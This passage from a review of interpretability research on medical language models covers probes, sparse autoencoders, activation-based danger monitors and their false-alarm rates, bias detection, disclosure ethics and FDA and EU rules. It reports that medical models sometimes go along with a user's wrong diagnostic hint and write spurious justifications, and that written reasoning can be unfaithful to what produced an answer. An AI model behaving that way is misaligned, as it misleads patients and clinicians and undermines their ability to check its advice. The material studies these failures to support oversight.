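Free text therefore helped the smallest model and hurt the other two, although the difference for Qwen could easily be due to chance. Random guessing is also too weak a baseline for these percentages. Half of the vignettes have two acceptable levels, and C is acceptable for 38 of the 60, so a model that always answered C would score 63%.

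This baseline helps explain the 4B model's gain. On 14 vignettes, the model was right only in free text, and on 13 of those it chose B when answering by letter but recommended C in prose. The researchers then tested every other assignment of the four letters to the options. The model chose the same advice in 64.5% of these trials and the same letter in 22.4%, so a simple preference for the letter B doesn't explain its errors. Its accuracy also rose nearly to the free-text level, so something about the original pairing of letters and advice had biased it towards answers one level too low.

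The 4B model also missed all four clear emergencies whether it answered with a letter or in free text, so the format did not cause this failure. Across the 1,380 reordered prompts, it chose the emergency department twice, while the larger Gemma chose it 126 times and Qwen 97 times. Perhaps the 4B model can't recognise these emergencies, or perhaps its training made it reluctant to recommend the emergency department. The second explanation is possible in principle, since *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* reports that training a model to withhold medical answers need not remove the underlying information.

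The 12B model did better with letters than with free text on six vignettes. In five of them, its free-text answer was one level away from the letter it chose. In one of these five, the case of ketoacidosis without test results, it chose D, but the judges read its prose as C, much as they had with the larger models. Four other free-text answers from this model didn't commit to a single level, but the judges scored all four as correct under the ordinary scale, so they don't explain its lower accuracy in free text.

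### Following urgency to the answer

The answer instructions may have caused these differences by changing either how the model represents the patient or how it turns that representation into an answer. To compare these explanations, the researchers trained probes to predict whether D was an acceptable level for each patient. The probes used sparse autoencoder features from one late layer, taken either across the whole vignette or at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its letter or begins its reply.

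| Model | Vignette, letter format | Vignette, free text | Last token, letter format | Last token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The AUROCs for the vignette are nearly identical in the two formats, but this gives little support to the second explanation because they could hardly have differed. The answer instructions come after the vignette, so they can't affect its activations, which are the same in both formats apart from small numerical effects. The researchers acknowledge that this guarantees some of the similarity. A fairer test of the first explanation would put the instructions before the vignette and then compare the vignette's activations. The researchers did try this order on the 4B model, but they used it to predict which answers would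 change between formats, not to look for changes in how the model represented urgency.

The models may also represent emergencies less well than the high AUROCs suggest. D was acceptable for 28 patients, but C was also acceptable for 24 of them, so only four vignettes describe a clear emergency. The probes therefore mostly separated patients who might need emergency care from the rest.

The training data also probably leaked into the test data. The 60 vignettes describe 30 patients, each once with measurements and once without, and both versions have the same correct level. The researchers held out one vignette at a time, so the probe had usually been trained on the other version of the same patient, with the correct label. It could score well by matching the two versions. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this, because the two versions would then often have different labels. Holding out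 both versions together would fix the leak, and a word-count baseline would also be useful.

The probes did worse at the last token, significantly so for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen. The AUROC fell by about as much in free text, which had no multiple-choice instructions, so the drop probably didn't happen because those instructions displaced the clinical information. The comparison also sets each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the vignette against its activation at one token, which will usually contain less detail about the patient.

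Qwen's result at the last token shows that a probe can miss information the model uses to answer. The probe's AUROC was close to chance, yet Qwen chose an acceptable letter for 45 of the 60 patients, including A for five of the eight whose only correct level was A. Information about urgency must therefore have reached this token by the last layer. It may have arrived after the layer that the researchers examined, or the sparse autoencoder may have lost it because it reconstructed Qwen's activations rather poorly.

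### What the active features can tell us

The researchers also tracked three "medical" features in each model. They chose features that were active on most medical texts but on few texts about other topics, such as puppies or sourdough. All three were active on clinical words in many vignettes, but they were inactive at the last token in every case and every model.

These three features are very broad, so their inactivity isn't strong evidence that the model had stopped using clinical information. In Gemma 3 4B, none of them was active anywhere in the asthma vignette without measurements, one of the two asthma vignettes that accounted for most of ChatGPT Health's misses. They also weren't among the 20 most active features at the last token in free text. A feature that responds to a word such as "blood" may be inactive at the end of an instruction even if the model is about to use what it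 has inferred about the patient.

For the two Gemma models, the researchers then measured how much each feature directly raised or lowered the scores of the four letters. If *a* is the feature's activation, *d* its direction and *u* the output direction for a letter, the contribution is

*contribution = a × (d · u)*.

They summed the absolute values of these contributions. Features that were most active after the vignette accounted for 93.2% of the total in Gemma 3 4B and 91.9% in Gemma 3 12B, and the three medical features accounted for none of it.

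This total is a poor measure of why the model chose one letter over another. Suppose a feature for "answer with a letter" adds 5 points to each of the four letters, and a feature for "dangerously ill" adds 1 point to D alone. The first feature accounts for 20 of the 21 points, or 95%, but only the second affects which letter the model chooses. A better measure is the difference in points between the chosen letter and the runner-up. Features that were most active in the vignette contributed 22.6% of that difference in Gemma 3 12B. In Gemma 3 4B, their share varied too much between cases to distinguish it from zero.

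The researchers also sorted features by where they were most active, which doesn't reveal what they represent. A feature for "this patient should go to hospital now" might be most active when the model chooses its answer. The researchers would then class it with the answer instructions, even though it depended on the patient. They say they don't yet know what these features encode. Their calculation also leaves out the effects of later layers and anything that the sparse autoencoder failed to capture.

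Natural-language autoencoder descriptions of Gemma 3 12B's activations show a similar pattern, but the medical topic became less prominent without disappearing. At the end of the vignette, all 60 descriptions were mainly about the clinical content. At the last token of the letter format, all 60 were mainly about the multiple-choice format but still mentioned medical content as a secondary subject. The judges sorted the descriptions only by topic, and a mention of medicine does not show that the activations represented urgency.

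To test for a causal effect, the researchers removed the three features in Gemma 3 4B that best matched the difference between the formats, and separately steered its activations away from the letter format. These interventions changed at most 2 of the 60 answers. But removing the features was a weak test, because it altered each activation by only about 0.4% of its size on average. Swapping activations at the last token between the two formats would be more informative, and the researchers plan to do this.

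These results fit the idea that the format mainly affects the choice of answer, but they don't establish it. They also don't directly explain ChatGPT Health's failures, because ChatGPT Health wrote an explanation before its answer letter and could draw on it when choosing, while the smaller models had to choose immediately. The probes tested urgency, so the study doesn't show whether any of the models represented asthma or ketoacidosis.

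### Evidence that models don't grade correctly

A different kind of clinical information is the strength of the evidence behind a medical claim. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether 22 open models represent this strength and whether they can state it. The models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, and some had extra training in medicine or reasoning. The study used 20,611 short claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low.

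Linear probes could decode the grade to some extent in every model, with a median AUROC of 0.718. When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models for the grade directly, the median accuracy was 22.2%, compared with about 47% for the probes. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt didn't help, and the median was 21.8%. These comparisons exclude six models that gave no usable grades without examples.

Accuracy exaggerates the gap, because the grades weren't equally common. Of the 3,093 claims in the test set, 1,501 had the grade "low", so a system that always answered "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the typical probe. The probes had learned from 14,425 labelled claims how common each grade was, and the models hadn't.

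Rank correlation is a fairer measure because it depends on whether stronger claims score higher than weaker ones. It is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relationship. The probes' scores correlated modestly with the correct grades (median 0.342), but the models' stated grades had almost no relation to them (median −0.034 without examples and 0.075 with examples).

The models may have done badly partly because the grading scheme was unusual. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically updated database of clinical trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by the database's score for risk of bias and divided them into three bands, labelled "moderate", "low" and "very low" from best to worst. The prompt contained only a one-sentence finding and a request to rate the evidence, so a model could not have inferred this rule. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts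 or some further training might narrow the gap.

### Was there anything to pass on?

The study's unusually thorough controls give reason to doubt that its probes detect medical understanding. A classifier that used only words and short strings of letters reached an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the probe on any of the 22 models. Adding the models' activations to this classifier lowered its score in all 22 cases. The best probe was on the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which would be odd if the probes were detecting medical understanding.

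The probes also failed to generalise across grading schemes. The claims came from the trial database and two US panels that grade preventive care, and each of the three sources had its own scheme. When Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two schemes and tested them on the third, the median AUROC was 0.520, close to chance. On medical topics absent from their training data, the median was 0.580, with results ranging from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.000 for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores were on topics whose claims all came from one source, so the probe could succeed by recognising the source.

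Still, the probes beat a classifier based on claim length, hedging and word frequency by about 0.11. Within a single source, their median AUROC was 0.599. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the probes' signal is real but largely reflects vocabulary.

The study also separated the strength of evidence from truth, since a well-supported treatment can later turn out not to work. On a set of claims where the two were statistically unrelated, the direction for evidence strength predicted truth no better than chance. The directions for evidence strength and truth were also at right angles, but this adds little evidence that they are distinct, because even random directions in a model's high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles.

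The words of a claim contain clues to its grade, and a classifier with thousands of labelled examples can learn to use them. The models may never have combined those clues into a judgement that they could report, so for most of these claims it is misleading to say that the models know the strength of the evidence but fail to state it. Steering weakly supports this reading, since in six models, pushing activations along the direction for evidence strength changed the models' stated certainty no more reliably than pushing them in random directions.

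A probe could still help find weakly supported claims. Probes trained to flag "low" and "very low" claims had a median AUROC of 0.692. Their median accuracy was 70.6%, but flagging every claim would have been right 72.9% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh also notes that an ordinary text classifier does about as well as the probes.

Asking a model how confident it is may not reveal its errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

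## What does this mean for the safety of clinical advice tools?

A probe for danger could monitor a model's activations as the model answers a patient, and send the case to a nurse or doctor if the activations suggest danger but the answer doesn't. This could be useful even though attempts to correct models by changing their internal activations have mostly failed, because a person would correct the answer.

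### How many of a monitor's warnings would be right?

That depends heavily on how common dangerous cases are. In *Interpretability without actionability*, 12 of the 200 real patient messages (6%) described a hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor flags 90% of hazards (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of benign cases unflagged (its specificity).

Of 1,000 cases, 60 would be hazards, and the monitor would flag 54 of them. It would also wrongly flag 94 of the 940 benign cases. The share of flags that are right is then

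*54 / (54 + 94) ≈ 36%*.

For any prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the formula is

*share right = p s / (p s + (1 − p)(1 − c))*.

The monitor could be worth having even though nearly two out of three warnings would be false alarms. A nurse who read the 148 flagged messages would see 54 of the 60 hazards, whereas 148 messages picked at random would contain about nine hazards. The main risk is that so many false alarms would lead the nurse to stop taking the warnings seriously.

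The same monitor would look much better or worse with a different group of patients:

| Cases | Share that are hazards | Correct flags per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's physician-written cases | 66% | 594 | 34 | 95% |
| All 400 of the study's cases | 36% | 324 | 64 | 84% |
| The study's real messages | 6% | 54 | 94 | 36% |
| An imagined lower-risk group | 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

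A developer who tested the monitor only on invented cases could therefore report that 95% of its flags were correct, even though most of its flags in a clinic would be wrong.

The table keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed, but both would probably change too, because probes tend to lose accuracy on new kinds of text. If specificity fell to 80% at a prevalence of 6%, only 22% of flags would be right. A clinic would have to measure both on its own patients, which takes a lot of data when hazards are rare. If a probe caught 11 of 12 hazards, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 65% to 99%. To test it on 100 hazards at 6% prevalence, staff would need to label around 1,700 messages.

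The 36% also counts flags on hazards that the model's answer had already caught. On the study's original count, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers flagged 45% of hazards and 16% of benign cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the answers would leave about 33 hazards and 793 benign cases unflagged. The monitor would correctly flag 30 of these and wrongly flag 79, so about 27% of its flags would be right. If the answers caught 73% of hazards, as they did on the refined count, and their false alarms stayed the same, that share would fall to about 16%. A monitor's warnings therefore become less reliable as the model's answers improve. Both percentages are probably too high, because they assume that the monitor detects the hazards the model missed as well as it detects the ones the model caught.

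Monitoring for a single rare disease is much harder. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 tired patients have Addison's disease. The same monitor would flag nine of them and 999 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, its specificity would have to be about 99.9%. No one has shown that a probe for an unnamed diagnosis comes close to that specificity.

A clinic should also compare such a monitor with an ordinary text classifier, or with a second model that checks the message for signs of danger. Either might perform as well, and both work with commercial models whose activations only the developer can read.

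### Can internal evidence check a model's written reasoning?

Doctors may judge a tool's advice by the reasons it gives. Those reasons are faithful if they describe what led the model to its answer. In the case of the tired man with swollen ankles, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation was medically sound, but the attribution graph didn't confirm that it was faithful.

More worryingly, medical models may go along with a wrong answer suggested by the user and write a medically spurious justification for it, according to Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*. A doctor who already suspected the wrong disease could mistake this for independent support. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examined answers to clinical questions together with their explanations and found that even correct answers can rest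 on biased reasoning.

Researchers can detect some unfaithful reasoning without looking inside the model. They could add the sentence "My brother thinks it's just burnout" to the case of the man with darkened skin, low sodium and high potassium. Suppose the model recommends a cortisol test without that sentence, but recommends rest when the sentence is included. If its explanation for recommending rest mentions only the man's tiredness, the explanation leaves out the brother's opinion, which changed the answer.

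Internal evidence could help show where the error arose, which might affect how a developer fixes it. If the model still represented Addison's disease while recommending rest, the brother's opinion probably affected the choice of advice more than the diagnosis. If the representation had disappeared, the opinion may have changed the diagnosis itself.

But internal evidence is better at raising doubts about an explanation than at confirming it. A feature for low sodium can be active even if the finding didn't affect the answer, and an inactive feature proves little. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz found that the tendency to follow wrong hints in MedGemma 27B was spread widely and took different forms from layer to layer, so monitoring one feature would not be enough. Steering tailored to the type of prompt reduced the problem more than fixed steering did, but there was a trade-off between resisting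 hints and retaining medical knowledge.

Metzger and colleagues favour sparse autoencoders over written reasoning because they think written reasoning reflects the explanation the model scores as most fitting, rather than what it actually used to reach its answer. But they also warn against treating a sequence of active features across layers as a faithful reconstruction of the model's reasoning. That warning is sensible, because the preeclampsia case needed an inhibition test as well as a graph.

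Asking a model for its reasons can also change its answer. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text in nine languages. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning lowered the average score for 82 of the 95 models (86.3%). The losses were fairly small for the strongest models, such as 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 for GPT-4o, and no model gained more than 2.2 points.

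These results measure accuracy, so they don't show how often the reasoning was unfaithful. Many of the tasks involved extracting or coding information, where there may be little to reason about. The models are also old now, and weaker models lost more accuracy, so current ones may lose less. Still, a developer who adds explanations to a tool should retest its answers, because the new version may give different advice.

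Written reasoning may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Can researchers find bias inside a model?

A model might give different advice to two patients who differ only in gender or race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for the activations that represent these characteristics and then changed them. The first version of the paper (February 2025) covered one open model, OLMo-7B, and the published version covers three.

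In all three models, information about the patient's gender was highly concentrated in certain multilayer perceptron layers, and activation patching there could reliably change it. When the models wrote vignettes about patients with particular conditions, patching changed the patient's gender. It also affected clinical predictions that are correlated with gender, including a patient's risk of depression.

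The second result matters more for safety because it shows that the representation of gender influenced a medical judgement, though not that the influence was wrong. Doctors diagnose depression about twice as often in women as in men, so a model with little other information about a patient might reasonably estimate a higher risk for a woman. The same difference would be harder to defend between a man and a woman with identical answers on a depression questionnaire. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare the size of the model's adjustment with the real difference in risk between similar men and women.

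A simpler test is to change "he" to "she" in the text and see whether the prediction changes. This works on any model, and developers should probably start with it. Patching is more useful when the text only hints at gender. *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2025) raises the concern that models can infer patients' demographic details, so deleting the explicit words may not stop a model from using those details.

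Race was harder to isolate than gender because its representation was spread over more layers and tokens. Patching one layer and token therefore transferred only part of it, and Ahsan and colleagues could change it only to a degree. One possible reason for the spread is that every "he" or "her" in a clinical note repeats the patient's gender, while the note may mention race once or only suggest it through a name, place or language. If patching race at one point doesn't change a prediction, that is weak evidence that the model does not use race.

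In a follow-up, *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for single features instead. They identified sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 models that appear to correlate with Black individuals, and asked whether such features could reveal when a model links race to stigmatising ideas. Auditors could watch for such a feature in cases where race is medically irrelevant, though they would miss any part of the representation outside it.

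*How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* found that efforts to reduce gender bias can introduce ethnicity bias, and that gender bias in the models' representations varied considerably between medical specialties. A developer who corrects a model's predictions about depression would therefore have to retest the model on other groups and specialties.

### Should a tool mention a disease the user didn't ask about?

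Suppose the man with Addison's disease asks a chatbot only for a diet that will give him more energy. He pastes in his blood results and mentions that he gets dizzy and his skin has darkened. A probe on the model's activations gives a high score for Addison's disease, but the model is about to reply with a meal plan.

The case for telling him is strong. Untreated Addison's disease can lead to a fatal adrenal crisis, and a blood test could detect it. He can't ask about a disease he has never heard of. We would expect a doctor who noticed the same pattern while answering a question about diet to bring it up.

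The case against telling him is that the probe could easily be wrong. A false alarm can cause weeks of worry and unnecessary tests. An active disease feature may also reflect only an association, as the meningitis features apparently did in the patient whose headache began at the gym.

One way to weigh these is to compare their expected effects. If *p* is the chance that the warning is right, *B* is the benefit of a correct warning and *H* is the harm of a false one, then warning the user is worthwhile when

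*p B > (1 − p) H*, or *p > H / (B + H)*.

If a correct warning does 50 times as much good as a false one does harm, warnings are worthwhile on balance when more than 1 in 51, or about 2%, are correct. The monitor for general hazards would easily meet this threshold, since 36% of its flags were right, but the monitor for Addison's disease in tired patients would not, since less than 1% were. The harm also depends on what the tool tells the user. Wrongly advising someone to see a doctor this week does less harm than wrongly telling them they have a lifelong disease, so the tool can give that advice with less certainty.

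But this man's low sodium, high potassium and darkened skin already make Addison's disease far more likely than it is for most people who feel tired. The tool could cite those findings, which a doctor could check, and advise him to see a doctor promptly. It wouldn't need to mention the probe. If a tool can't identify anything in the text that supports a diagnosis, the threshold for raising it should be much higher.

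Probes also create a privacy risk. A language model may represent a disease while doing something unrelated to health, such as editing an email in which someone complains of tiredness and dizziness. The harm is limited as long as these activations are temporary and nobody reads them. But a probe could turn them into a record that a person may have a particular disease, which a company could store, sell or be required to give to a court. The email might also describe someone other than the user, who never agreed to have their health assessed.

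EU data protection law gives health data special protection, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can extend to data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. A company that runs disease probes on ordinary conversations could therefore be processing health data without a valid legal basis, even if no user mentions an illness. Even a wrong result could do harm, since a false record of a serious disease could hurt someone who applies for insurance.

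Some people also prefer not to know. A person with a family history of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, may have decided against being tested. A chatbot that mentioned the disease in answer to a question about clumsiness would override that decision.

Tying disclosure to what the user came for seems fairest. Someone who uses a symptom checker has asked about their health and would probably want to hear about a dangerous possibility. A general assistant should not run disease probes unless the user has agreed, but it can still respond to an obvious emergency in the text. Developers could also ask users beforehand whether they want to hear about serious conditions beyond their question, and delete the probe's scores once the tool has replied.

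### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, much depends on whether a tool counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its current position in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29. This nonbinding guidance explains how the FDA interprets a law that exempts some software for health professionals.

To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information about a patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

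Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers doesn't qualify, so the FDA treats it as a device, although it chooses not to enforce some requirements for certain lower-risk products. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify either, because a professional probably won't have time to review its reasons. The FDA links this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which can lead people to follow bad advice or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. The FDA thinks time pressure makes both errors more likely.

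To make a review possible, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, what data they used and how well it performed. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and identify missing information. None of this requires anyone to inspect a model's activations. The warning "internal activations suggest danger" would probably not be enough on its own, because the FDA wants recommendations to rest on information that the professional can understand independently, such as the patient's low sodium.

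The FDA hasn't yet settled its approach to generative AI, the type that writes text or creates images. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper asking how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that hundreds of others commented. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). This is largely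 true for internal monitors, since clinics usually can't see a commercial model's activations.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates transparency and oversight more directly, but its main rules on them don't apply yet. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed both articles in July. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems covered by product laws such as those on medical devices.

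The July regulation also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equal protection. A proposal by the European Commission (2025) to revise medical-device law would change the list of product laws that the Act relies on, so the rules for medical AI may change again before 2028. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to reveal a disease that it represents internally.

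The July regulation also makes it easier to test for bias. Developers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data, such as a patient's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. The regulation lets developers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI do the same where strictly necessary.

### Does looking inside a model support oversight or give false reassurance?

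Metzger and colleagues think that internal inspection can support oversight, as long as people use it to audit a model and not to prove that its advice is safe. For example, if a model recommended an unsafe drug, inspection might reveal whether it had ignored an allergy in the patient's notes or learned a misleading association. The developer could then look for other cases with the same fault. This seems realistic for investigating a serious error, when experts have time to test several explanations, but less realistic for every consultation. Training a single sparse autoencoder can cost $1,000–4,000, each layer needs its own, and physicians have to label the features.

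Critics doubt that explanations help even then. *Interpretability without actionability* cites a 2021 argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that current methods for explaining medical AI offer "false hope", because explanations produced after the fact don't reliably show when a model is wrong. It also cites Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions need models people can understand from the start. Both arguments predate the recent work on language models, but the problem remains. A doctor who sees a list of sensible medical features may trust an answer more, even if those features had no effect on it.

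*Interpretability without actionability* adds that rules in the EU and US are based on the assumption that understanding a model lets people correct its errors, which its own experiments call into question. That conclusion goes too far, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person can disregard or override the output, and a nurse can do this without changing the model's activations. The failed corrections are much less of a problem for a system in which a person makes the final decision than for developers who want the model to repair itself.

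False reassurance is most likely when the monitor doesn't flag a case. With the assumed figures, six of the 852 unflagged cases would be hazards, or 0.7%, so staff could reasonably spend less time on them. If the monitor were then used in a new clinic where its sensitivity was only 60%, it would miss 24 hazards instead of six, and 2.8% of the unflagged cases would be hazards. But warnings would fall only from 148 to 130 per 1,000 cases, so staff might not notice that anything had changed.

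The clinic could detect this by having someone regularly review a random sample of the cases that the monitor didn't flag. In a sample of 500, the reviewer would expect to find three or four hazards if the monitor was working as intended, and about 14 if its sensitivity had fallen to 60%.
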